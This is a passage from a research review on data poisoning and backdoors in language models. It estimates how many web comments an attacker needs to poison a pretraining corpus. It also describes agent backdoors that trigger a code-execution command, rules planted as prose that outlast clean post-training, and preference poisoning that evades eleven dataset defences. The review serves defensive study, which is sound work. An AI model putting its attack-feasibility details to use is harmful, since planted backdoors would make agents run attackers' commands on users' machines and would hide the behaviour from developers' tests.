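Both routes rely on a source the attacker knows developers will use. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. About 97% of the documents available for it come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could add text to those ordinary pages by leaving comments.

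### From comment to corpus

They estimated the chance that a page taken at random from the crawl could carry a planted comment all the way into the finished corpus. It is the product of three probabilities, each measured on the pages that remain after the step before:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them.

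The second concerns the step that turns a saved web page into plain text. A crawler stores the page's code, and the developer's software then extracts the readable text. The software discards menus and other clutter, and may also discard comments. To test this, the researchers replaced the real comments in saved pages with planted questions and answers averaging about 38 words, then ran the extraction tool that Dolma 3 uses. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

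The pages then went through Dolma 3's filters. Simple rules on matters such as length, repetition and symbols let 28.8% through. Of those, 40.4% passed a check that the text was in English, and 47.1% of the remainder satisfied a classifier that scores writing quality. Together that is 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%. The whole chain gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The filters rejected most pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed, only slightly more than with planted ones. Most web text fails these tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the models that Dolma 3 was built for, reports that the early filtering steps cut 252.6 billion crawled documents to 38.7 billion, a loss of about 85%. The comparable steps removed about 88% of the pages with planted comments. The filters score each document as a whole, so a short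 comment under a well-written article benefits from the article's score.

### How many pages an attacker would have to try

To end up with 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, an attacker would need

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need between 100,000 and 1 million pages, which they consider feasible for someone who automates the work. The figure of 190,000 includes every page the attacker tries, and more than 96% of those have no comments. The attacker would need to leave comments on only a little over 6,000 pages.

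In other ways, the estimate rests on assumptions that favour the attacker. A page that displays comments may not accept one from a stranger. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comments, the researchers found some 84,000 forms that didn't require an account, or roughly 23%. If the attacker can post only on pages like these, the number of pages to try rises to about 820,000. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers tested posting only on copies of websites that they ran themselves, so they couldn't measure how many planted comments spam filters and moderators would stop.

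The target of 250 pages may also be too low, because a 38-word comment is only about 50 tokens long. With one comment per page, they would contain roughly 12,500 poisoned tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Nobody has tested whether so little text would create a backdoor.

### Why advertisements failed

Paid advertisements appear unlikely to carry planted text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay to put words on thousands of other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. A typical web advertisement loads only when a visitor's browser runs a script that holds an auction and fetches the winner's advertisement. Common Crawl saves the page without running its scripts, so it stores only the empty slot.

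Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them showed the advertisement in a separate frame whose contents the surrounding page can't access. Only 5.6% contained readable text, and none of it came from advertisers. It was stray code and topic suggestions that Google displays when no advertisement fills the slot.

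### Different filters, different odds

The 0.13% estimate comes from one set of tools, and other developers use different ones. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same web pages through three common extraction tools and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one tool, only 39% passed with more than one. A comment that reaches one developer's corpus may therefore be missing from another's.

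The filters vary even more. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the pipelines behind three open corpora, C4, FineWeb and DCLM, and fed them text from a service that gives AI crawlers articles with deliberate errors. C4's pipeline kept 50.8% of the text, FineWeb's 13.0% and DCLM's 0.1%. All three filtered the text by its format, not its accuracy. In another test, a small formatting change raised the share of pages that passed FineWeb's filters from 16% to 92%.

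The number of pages an attacker would have to try depends heavily on the filtering pipeline, which a commercial developer chooses in private. Ordinary pages from the raw crawl passed the C4 pipeline 15.3% of the time and the DCLM pipeline 0.2% of the time. Replacing the 5.5% in the calculation above with these rates gives about 67,000 pages for C4 and about 5 million for DCLM. This range is rough because the rates cover whole pages in many languages.

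Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested poison that is known to work, including the data behind Rando and Tramèr's SUDO backdoor. The poisoned text passed the filtering pipelines at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the same text without poison, so the filters barely distinguished between them.

Their study offers a small check on simulations of this kind. Common Crawl had stored 36 pages of nonsense from a trap for AI crawlers in two of its 2025 crawls, and the researchers found one of the 36 in the published FineWeb corpus. Their rebuilt pipeline had kept 3.0% of such pages, so they would expect about one. A single page can't confirm the rate, but it shows that deliberate junk has passed from a website into a published corpus. Campaigns that planted text to influence models are better evidence of what attackers can do, and a later section covers them.

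### What rewriting removes

After filtering, some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in pages that had already passed the filters, using 250 to 310 pages for each, and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| What the researchers planted | Share that survived rewriting |
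|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Answers to harmful requests | 70.0% |
| The trigger attached to those harmful requests | 6.7% |
| Claims that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

The third and fourth rows come from the same documents. The rewriting model usually kept the harmful answer but dropped the trigger, a short meaningless string. The remaining text may still be bad for the model, but it can no longer plant the backdoor.

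Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for multiple-choice questions in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. They planted triggers in the questions and had three newer models, including GPT 5.4, paraphrase the questions. Paraphrasing removed strings of rare tokens every time and invisible characters almost every time. When the trigger was the question's topic, it survived in at least 99.6% of cases, and when it was the way the answer options were labelled, it always survived. Both of these triggers still worked more than 99% of the time after training on the rewritten questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase keeps whatever belongs to the meaning or the required format, and can drop anything else.

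Neither study included an authority cue, so what follows is inference. A rewriting model would probably delete a marker made of odd characters that repeatedly appears before instructions, because the marker adds nothing to the meaning of the text. A cue that consists of a writing style should also survive poorly, because the model rewrites the text in its own style.

A rule stated in prose is more likely to survive. Suppose the documents in the hotel example had said, in ordinary sentences, that messages with a certain reference code come from the operator. That resembles a claim about a brand, and about two-thirds of the brand claims survived. The code might survive too, because the sentence makes little sense without it. But the researchers counted a claim as surviving if its meaning remained, even if the wording changed. If an attacker's cue is an exact phrase, the rule could therefore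 survive without the phrase.

Rewriting helps the developer even when some planted copies survive, because the attacker then needs more pages to get the same number of copies into the corpus. If 6.7% of triggers survive, the attacker needs about 15 times as many pages as without rewriting, or nearly 3 million. If 65.3% of stated rules survive, the attacker needs only about one and a half times as many. A developer who trains on the original pages alongside the rewritten ones loses most of this protection.

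The surviving copies can be enough to do damage. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, paraphrased poisoned fine-tuning data before training four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on it. This lowered the average attack success rate across five kinds of backdoor from 74.6% to 41.0%. When they also showed the rewriting model harmless examples similar to each text, the rate fell to 30.7%. Fine-tuning data usually contains a far higher share of poison than a web corpus would, so these rates are a poor guide to pretraining, but they suggest that rewriting weakens backdoors more often than it eliminates them.

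### What the comments did to models

To test whether planted comments change a model, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3. They mixed in short exchanges that favoured one name over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They gave each model pairs of answers that were identical except that the two names were swapped, and recorded how often it gave the attacker's version the higher probability. Clean models did so slightly more than half the time.

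The table shows the rise above a clean model of the same size, in percentage points. The poison rates are shares of tokens.

| Parameters | After pretraining, 0.001% poison | After pretraining, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

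Pretraining with 0.1% poison moved every model by about 20 points, whatever its size. At 0.001%, the larger models moved further than the smaller ones. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. The 0.001% rate therefore meant about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. The bigger shift may reflect this larger amount of poison, as Souly and colleagues' count rule would predict. At 0.1%, even the smallest model trained on 2.6 million poisoned tokens, and the effect had probably levelled off.

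The last column shows the effect of clean fine-tuning on chat and safety examples, which removed more of the shift from larger models. This is encouraging for developers, especially since the fine-tuning wasn't aimed at the planted preference. But the test may exaggerate how much of the shift was removed, because the researchers questioned each pretrained model in the same format as its poison and the fine-tuned models only in a chat format. Some of the preference may have remained without showing up in the new format.

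The format of the poison may also have affected how much of its effect remained after fine-tuning. The table shows results for comments that imitated a chat, with user and assistant labels that a filter could easily catch. Comments without labels worked almost as well on the largest pretrained model, raising its preference by 18.2 points, but fine-tuning removed this effect completely, while 2.2 points remained for comments in a question-and-answer format. Differences this small could be chance, but if they are real, the comments that look most natural on a web page are also the least likely to affect a finished assistant.

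The experiment shows that text in the form of comments can influence a pretrained model. But a brand preference involves neither a trigger nor obedience, so the experiment doesn't show whether such text could teach a model whom to obey, or whether fine-tuning would remove what it learned as easily.

### Handling comments separately

Current pipelines treat a comment as part of the page it appears on. Graf and colleagues propose that extraction software should recognise comments and either drop them or filter them separately, so that a planted comment no longer benefits from the article above it. Dropping every comment would be simple, but it would discard the user posts that make many forums and question-and-answer sites useful. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added user text with more suspicion. Hu and colleagues favour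 giving less weight to anonymous web text in general, as one of several filters based on a text's source.

Website owners can act too, by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, or flagging repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues detected WordPress on 85% of the pages with comments, so most of the open forms in their count would close if WordPress required commenters to have accounts by default.

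## Agentic backdoors: rules stated in ordinary prose

Plain claims survived rewriting better than odd strings in Graf and colleagues' tests, but the claims they planted were only brand preferences. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether plain prose can plant a backdoor. They poisoned a pretraining corpus with documents that state a rule linking a trigger to a command. They then turned the models into agents that write commands for a user's computer. With one kind of trigger, the largest agent produced the attacker's command about half the time. Documents that stated the rule worked far better than sample conversations that showed an agent following it.

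### Building an agent on poisoned data

The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, and in the main runs 0.1% of the tokens were poison.

All the later training data was clean. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, a little under half of them command-line tasks. Preference training used about 9,400 pairs of replies to encourage safe answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct solutions to 200 command-line tasks. None of this training targeted prompt injection, and a commercial developer would do far more training overall.

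The payload was always the same command, which runs the attacker's code on the user's machine. The researchers counted a hit whenever the agent's reply contained that command. They tried two kinds of trigger:

- The rare string was a run of unusual characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent will read it.
- The file path was any path containing the name of Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work. An attacker who targets the company's own staff would not need to plant anything at this stage, because their everyday requests would mention such paths.

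The file-path trigger also worked on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data. After fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter agent responded to new paths about as often as to familiar ones (92.0% and 92.2%), so it had learned a general pattern.

### Showing a behaviour or stating a rule

Demonstration-based poison consists of examples of the planted behaviour. Here, each document was an invented conversation in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. As Zhang and colleagues had done, the researchers used public chat formats (32 in this case) and left out the one that the finished agent would use.

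Declaration-based poison states the planted rule as a fact, in ordinary prose. The poisoned documents, which included forum answers, software change notes and technical manuals, presented the link between trigger and command as a routine technical detail. They contained no chat formatting for a filter to catch.

The table shows the results for the largest model after all its training, averaged over three runs.

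| Trigger | Poison | At least one hit in 32 tries | Single tries that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | Declarations | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| File path | Demonstrations | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | Declarations | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | Demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Clean supervised fine-tuning exposed the backdoor by teaching the declaration-trained models to respond in the agent's chat format. On the 32-try measure, the models averaged 30.2% for the file path and 0.4% for the rare string straight after pretraining, and 92.0% and 13.1% after fine-tuning. Later stages changed these figures little. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore have missed most of the problem.

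Ordinary tests of the finished agent would not have revealed the backdoor either. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command, and they solved about as many tasks as unpoisoned agents did.

### Why a stated rule might last longer

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a model a response, while declarations teach it something more like a belief. Clean post-training consists largely of conversations in which the assistant responds properly, so it competes with a planted conversational response. But it doesn't contradict a planted claim about which command a situation calls for, so the model can still use that claim in a chat format that the poison never contained.

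This explanation fits the gradient argument from the sleeper-agent research that clean training weakens a backdoor only to the extent that the two pull the model's parameters in opposite directions. But the researchers did not test the explanation, for example by asking the agents questions about the rule to see whether they treated it as true.

The result may also have simpler explanations. Every declaration puts the trigger and the exact command close together, so a model could learn that one string tends to follow the other without holding anything like a belief. The declarations were also more varied, with 50 writing styles compared with 20 for the demonstrations, and were spread over about 500,000 short documents. These declarations beat these demonstrations by a wide margin, but the experiment doesn't show which difference between them was responsible.

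### One hit in 32 tries

If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, a single-try success rate of p would give a 1 − (1 − p)³² chance of at least one success in 32 tries. For the demonstrations with the file-path trigger, a single-try rate of 0.1% would give 3.2%, which matches the reported result.

If the rare string had the same chance of working on every request, a single-try rate of 1.8% would lead the agent to produce the command at least once in 32 tries on about 44% of requests. The researchers report only 10.5%, because the chance varied greatly between requests. On that 10.5% of requests, the agent produced the command in roughly 17% of tries (1.8 ÷ 10.5), and on the rest it did not produce it once in 32 tries.

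Repeating one task 32 times would therefore usually achieve nothing for an attacker. But if the agent met the string during 32 different tasks, as it might if the attacker left a marker on a popular web page, the chance of at least one hit would be close to the 44% that the formula gives.

### Two triggers, two kinds of request

Some of the gap between the file-path trigger's 92.7% and the rare string's 10.5% may come from the requests used to test them. The file-path requests asked for help setting up systems, and at least some mentioned running a remote setup script. The attacker's command does something similar, so it was a plausible answer. The researchers tested the rare string on unrelated tasks, such as finding files or reading logs, and deliberately removed requests to download or install anything.

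The researchers tested the poisoned agents on ordinary command-line tasks and on the rare-string tasks without the string, but they report no test of the setup requests with another company's file path. It isn't clear, then, how much of the effect depended on Anthropic's name and how much on the request for a setup script. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, so the poison was responsible.

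The rare string is the better guide to counterfeit authority cues, because the attacker already has to place the accompanying instruction somewhere the agent will read it. The rare-string test was still easier than a real attack in one respect, because the string didn't have to work from inside a separate tool result. The researchers appended it to the user's request in a block of context, such as a chat message or a piece of a log.

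### Larger models and smaller doses

The attack grew stronger with model size. The table shows the 32-try results for declarations at 0.1% poison after all training, with the lowest and highest of the three runs in brackets.

| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

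Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training, and they expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. The trend in the averages is clear, especially for the file path. But the largest of these models is tiny compared with commercial ones, and in Graf and colleagues' work, brand preferences showed the opposite trend after fine-tuning. The ranges are also wide, so an attacker could repeat the same attack and get very different results.

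The main runs used a lot of poison, with the attacker supplying 100 million tokens at the 0.1% rate. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of attempted pages reach a corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 380 million pages to place 500,000 documents, and those documents were several times as long as the comments in that study.

The researchers therefore tried smaller doses with the rare string and the largest model, in one run each. On the 32-try measure, the model scored 20.0% with the full dose, 0.8% with 50,000 documents, and 1.4% with 2,500 documents (0.0005% of tokens). A smaller dose is unlikely to work better, so the difference between the last two scores is probably noise.

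The 1.4% is the share of requests that produced the command at least once, 14 of 1,000. The rate per try was 0.07%, or about 22 of 32,000. The same tasks without the trigger never produced the command, so the poison seems to have had some effect, but an attacker could hardly rely on it. To place 2,500 documents, an attacker would still have to try about 1.9 million pages.

With 250 poisoned documents, which were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor did not appear in any of five runs across the three model sizes. Results in the middle of the range were unpredictable. In a smaller run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, including 50,000 poisoned documents, scored 20.8% for the rare string. That was more than twice the best score among models of the same size trained on ten times as much poison in a larger corpus. The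 higher score could be due to luck or to the smaller corpus, and one run is not enough to tell which.

### How deeply models hold implanted beliefs

The declarations adapt a research technique called synthetic document fine-tuning, which Wang and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025. Researchers choose a claim and write a detailed account of a world in which it is true. A language model turns the account into thousands of varied documents, such as news stories and textbook passages, and the researchers train a second model on them as if they were ordinary web text. Safety researchers use this to study how a model behaves when it holds a particular false belief, meaning that it consistently acts as if the false claim were true.

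Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deep such beliefs go. In most of their tests, they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 documents about one false claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then looked for three signs of a real belief:

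- The model should use the claim in related work. A model with the cake belief might be asked to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs.
- It should keep to the claim under pressure, including in a debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.
- Its hidden states for the claim should resemble those for things it knows to be true.

Models often defended most of the implanted beliefs in debate, and extra reasoning made little difference. The same claims placed in a prompt also affected the models' work, but the models often dropped them when challenged.

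Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. A model trained to believe in a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Probes built to pick out implanted falsehoods detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

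By this standard, a rule about a made-up marker might be one of the easier claims to implant. An attacker would run into trouble later, when the developer teaches the model that web pages have no authority. Slocum and colleagues don't address this, because they implanted beliefs after the model's post-training. Their tests measure how well a belief stands up to argument, which may have little to do with how well it survives more training.

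In at least one case, the effect of training on documents didn't last long. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents to make it more compassionate towards animals. It scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, but this advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. The documents also contained far more relevant text than the questions and answers, which may explain part of the initial lead.

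Hu and colleagues' backdoor lasted through nearly 30 times as many fine-tuning examples. The larger amount of poison may be one reason, and the rare trigger may be another. Ordinary training can change a general value because that value affects how a model answers ordinary questions, whereas a rule about a rare string affects almost nothing that such training covers.

### Knowing a rule without following it

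For a backdoor to work, the model must also act on what it has learned. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined this step with harmless rules. Midtraining takes place between pretraining and post-training, and some developers use it to train a model on documents about how it should behave.

In one experiment, a model assigned ships to trade routes. Researchers first trained one version on documents about dispatchers who follow a fictional charter of seven rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the profit motive always led to the same choice. The earlier documents determined what each version learned from these examples. When the researchers tested cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90%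 of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

The researchers undid this by replacing 2% of the examples (164) with ones in which the assistant chose profit over the charter. The first version then followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it could still recite the rules and endorsed them about as often as before. In another experiment, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but then chose the profitable ship.

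For an attacker, this means a finished model might know a planted rule about a marker and still ignore it. But the 164 examples contradicted the charter in exactly the situation the researchers tested, whereas hierarchy training would oppose an unknown marker only indirectly. Chen and colleagues' marker survived hierarchy training when they had planted it strongly.

Baines and colleagues also trained models on documents covering all seven rules, then on examples covering only five, and tested compliance with the other two. In GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model tested, the documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53%. In a 27-billion-parameter model, compliance rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two rules with descriptions.

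This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that descriptions work better than demonstrations, but a difference in the tasks may explain it. When the payload is one fixed command, a document that describes the behaviour also contains the full command, so the model only has to reproduce a string. To follow a charter rule, the model has to work out what to do in each new case, and a description seems to help less with that.

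### From one command to any order

The agent experiment differs from a counterfeit authority cue in the same way. Hu and colleagues planted a rule of the form "when this trigger appears, run this command". An attacker could use the same kinds of document to state a rule such as "text with this marker speaks for the operator". This rule would have the same form, but its payload would be whatever instruction followed the marker, so the model would have no fixed answer to memorise.

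Hu and colleagues say their results leave open whether behaviours that a model can't reduce to a memorised string would last equally well, such as commands that adapt to the user's system or hidden flaws tailored to a particular program. Banerjee and Aarne have a similar doubt about secret loyalties, which may require more precise changes to a model than an attacker can make through pretraining data.

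The open-ended rule has one advantage, which is that models already obey the operator, so the poison would need to implant only a false factual claim about who is speaking. Synthetic documents have worked best for implanting factual claims. Slocum and colleagues did not test beliefs about what a model ought to do.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a declared, open-ended authority rule. Several experiments cover parts of it.

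| Experiment | How the training data taught the behaviour | What the model had to do | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Examples of obeying marked text | Follow any marked instruction | Training against prompt injection |
| Hu and colleagues | Documents stating a rule | Produce one fixed command | Full clean post-training |
| Baines and colleagues | Documents stating rules, many with worked examples | Apply the rules to new cases | Instruction training, then task training |

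The closest harmless parallel to an open-ended marker taught through documents is Sutradhar and Roger's *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026). They tried to build a model that would accept any fact placed inside a particular tag. For each of thousands of false facts, they put the fact in the tag and followed it with a document that treated it as true. They then asked the model about new facts placed in the tag.

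An untrained Qwen3-8B model treated the new facts as its own knowledge in 9% of replies to simple questions. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model had never seen the test facts, so it had learned something general about the tag. Training on more facts seemed to matter more than adding documents about each one. In a separate test with 40 training facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the rate only from 28% to 32%.

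The tag resembles an authority cue because its content can vary. But it held facts for the model to accept, not orders that the model would have to put ahead of someone else's. The tag also sat in the system prompt, which already has high authority, and the researchers did not check whether its effect would survive later clean training. No document stated the rule about the tag. The model learned it from many examples, as Chen and colleagues' models did, so the experiment doesn't show that stating the rule plainly would have been enough.

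Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, because no one can guarantee clean training data. These checks would probably work less well against an open-ended cue, whose orders can look like normal work. Limiting what the agent can access, or asking a person to confirm sensitive actions, would help in both cases.

### Could pretraining text prepare the way?

Even if documents can't plant an authority cue by themselves, they might make a later attack easier. Pretraining text could teach a model that a certain marker belongs to a kind of official message. A few poisoned fine-tuning examples could then train the model to obey messages with that marker, and the examples might not need to explain the marker or look suspicious. No one appears to have tested this hypothesis with a backdoor.

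Harmless experiments give it some support. In Baines and colleagues' ship experiment, identical fine-tuning examples produced opposite behaviour depending on which documents the model was trained on first. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applies the same approach to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial Google model, using documents before chat training to influence how the model generalises from it. Documents could presumably prepare a model to learn bad traits in the same way.

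An attacker would have to get text into two separate datasets, though, and the second is usually private. The ship experiment also showed that a few contrary examples can cancel the effect of earlier documents. Researchers could test the idea by using fine-tuning to plant a harmless marker in two models, only one of which had already trained on documents about the marker, and comparing how many examples each model needed.

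## Synthetic and shared datasets as carriers

An attacker can do little to influence fine-tuning through web comments, because developers assemble that data themselves. But they take some of it from other models and from datasets uploaded by strangers, and whoever supplies that data can influence the model without getting past a crawler or a web filter.

### Why developers use other people's data

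Paying people to write tens of thousands of good answers is slow and expensive, and a language model can write them far more cheaply. An OpenAI model wrote the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca. Developers also use distillation, in which a smaller student model trains on the output of a larger teacher and picks up some of its abilities. For agents, that output is a record of whole tasks, with every command and result. *Kerkoporta* used this method to train models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 coding tasks that a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model had solved correctly. Instead of generating data, developers can also download a finished dataset or model from a public repository.

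An attacker who supplies a dataset can deliver poisoned examples in the right format, and these may make up a large share of the fine-tuning data, whereas someone who posts text on the web can only hope that a little of it gets collected. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes three entry points for attacks on agents, one of which is to contribute poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. The supplier is more exposed, however, because the developer knows where the dataset came from and can inspect all of it before training, so the attack depends on whether the poisoned examples can pass inspection.

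### Traits hidden in unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. Training a model on strings of random numbers could give it a preference for owls if the model that generated the numbers had that preference. The effect seemed of limited use to an attacker because it almost vanished when the two models came from different families, such as GPT-4o and Qwen. One explanation is that both models must start from the same initial parameters, which a dataset supplier can't arrange.

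Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found a version that doesn't have this limit. They had a teacher model answer the requests in the Alpaca dataset while favouring one of four subjects: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The answers had to be short, which left little room for the preference to show. The researchers then removed every answer that mentioned the subject, along with any that a second model judged even slightly favourable to it. What remained looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief, with answers such as a three-word explanation of what an API is.

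They fine-tuned four students on this data: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Google's Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B, an open model. They asked each student about 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite …" and counted how often it named the planted subject. Students trained on short answers from a neutral teacher almost never named it. Poisoned training raised the rate substantially in nearly every combination of subject, teacher and student, including when Gemma had written the data and GPT-4.1 was the student. The main exception was Stalin with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, perhaps because GPT-4.1 refused to play an admirer of his.

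The strength of the effect was hard to predict. In another test with data from Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Gemma-4-12B only 6%, even though Gemma-4-12B is much more closely related to the teacher. For Catholicism, the rates were 12% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma. In tests of 30 public figures on three sizes of Gemma 3, larger models picked up a preference for more of the figures.

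In all these tests, the data planted a preference. A student that likes Catholicism has not learned to take orders from anyone.

### Eleven defences

Draganov and colleagues tested the attack against 11 defences that clean the dataset before training, including a control that removed a random 10% of the examples. Several gave the defender information that no real defender would have. One defence was a judge, GPT-5.1-mini, that knew how the attack worked, which subject it promoted and which model had written the data. Another had the same model paraphrase every answer.

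The table shows how often the students named the planted subject after training on data written by Gemma.

| Student and subject | 10% removed at random | Filtered by informed judge | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
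| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The researchers call the reductions marginal, which is fair for the judge but less so for paraphrasing. Paraphrasing cut the rate by more than half in four of the eight rows, though it left a clear preference in most cases. With only about 50 questions per model, differences of a few points mean little.

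The judge and a filter based on word frequencies flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about as many as they flagged in clean data. The same kinds of filter caught every example of an older attack that used an odd trigger word, so they do work on the usual sort of poison. The judge failed partly because the researchers had already used the same model, with the attack explained to it, to clean the dataset before they tested the defences, which left little for a second pass to find. An attacker could do the same with any publicly available filter.

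Four more defences turned each example into a list of numbers and looked for unusual clusters or outliers. With these defences, GPT-4.1 mini still named the subject 30% to 82% of the time. The last defence was a classifier trained on real poisoned examples for the same four subjects. It sorted text into five classes (the four subjects and clean) with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. It eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the other three at 34% to 56%.

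### What the poison might be

The researchers don't know which features of the text carry the preference. Neither obvious hints nor exact wording can fully explain the effect, because it survived after the judge had removed the suspicious examples, and usually after paraphrasing too. Some examples in an earlier version of the work did contain hints, and readers suggested that these caused the whole effect. The pro-Stalin data, for instance, tended toward language about forging ahead and crushing dissent. The pro-British data included a list of party supplies with "bin liners", which the paraphrasing model changed to "trash bags".

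Poisoning was more effective when the dataset used open-ended requests. A dataset of 5,000 answers to requests such as "tell me a story" made Gemma-3 name Catholicism more than half the time. With requests that allowed less variety, the rate stayed below 20%. The researchers suspect that open-ended requests leave more room for the teacher model's preference to affect its answers.

They also tried to produce the effect by adding a fixed pro-Catholic vector to a teacher model's hidden states as it generated text. They did not filter the text, and some of it openly praised Catholicism, but it usually raised the rate to less than 20%. Text that openly expresses a view can therefore be worse at passing it on than text that seems to express no view, which is hard to explain.

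They tentatively suggest that models learn similar associations during pretraining because they all learn from human language. Admiration for a subject may go with slight habits of wording and framing. A student model that learns these habits might also acquire the admiration, whichever company built it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, planted claims often survived rewriting because a paraphrase keeps the meaning. Paraphrasing may also preserve some meaning that carries the admiration, though nobody can identify what that meaning is.

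If this explanation is right, the method is of limited use for planting a counterfeit authority cue, because an invented marker, unlike a well-known name, has no associations from pretraining for the data to call up. A student model taught to admire a well-known organisation might also become more willing to follow instructions that claim to come from it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and admiring a source is very different from letting it override the system prompt.

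The amount of poison needed is another obstacle. In the main tests, every example in the dataset was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean data, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. For instance, 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors depend on the number instead. A reader commenting on the team's blog post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* suggested that clean examples weaken a general preference, but not a backdoor whose trigger they never contain. If so, Phantom Transfer suits a supplier whose dataset makes up most of a fine-tuning run, but not one who contributes a few hundred examples to a large collection.

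### A trigger that the poison never mentions

Draganov and colleagues used two preferences to make a backdoor. A model that favoured Reagan reworded the requests, and a model that favoured Catholicism answered them. The researchers removed references to Reagan and Catholicism from the resulting request-answer pairs, then mixed 25,000 of these pairs with 25,000 clean ones.

All four students named Catholicism more often when a question about religion mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz. The backdoor survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. The students learned to react to Reagan's name from text that didn't contain it, so a defender who searched the poisoned half for the trigger would have found nothing.

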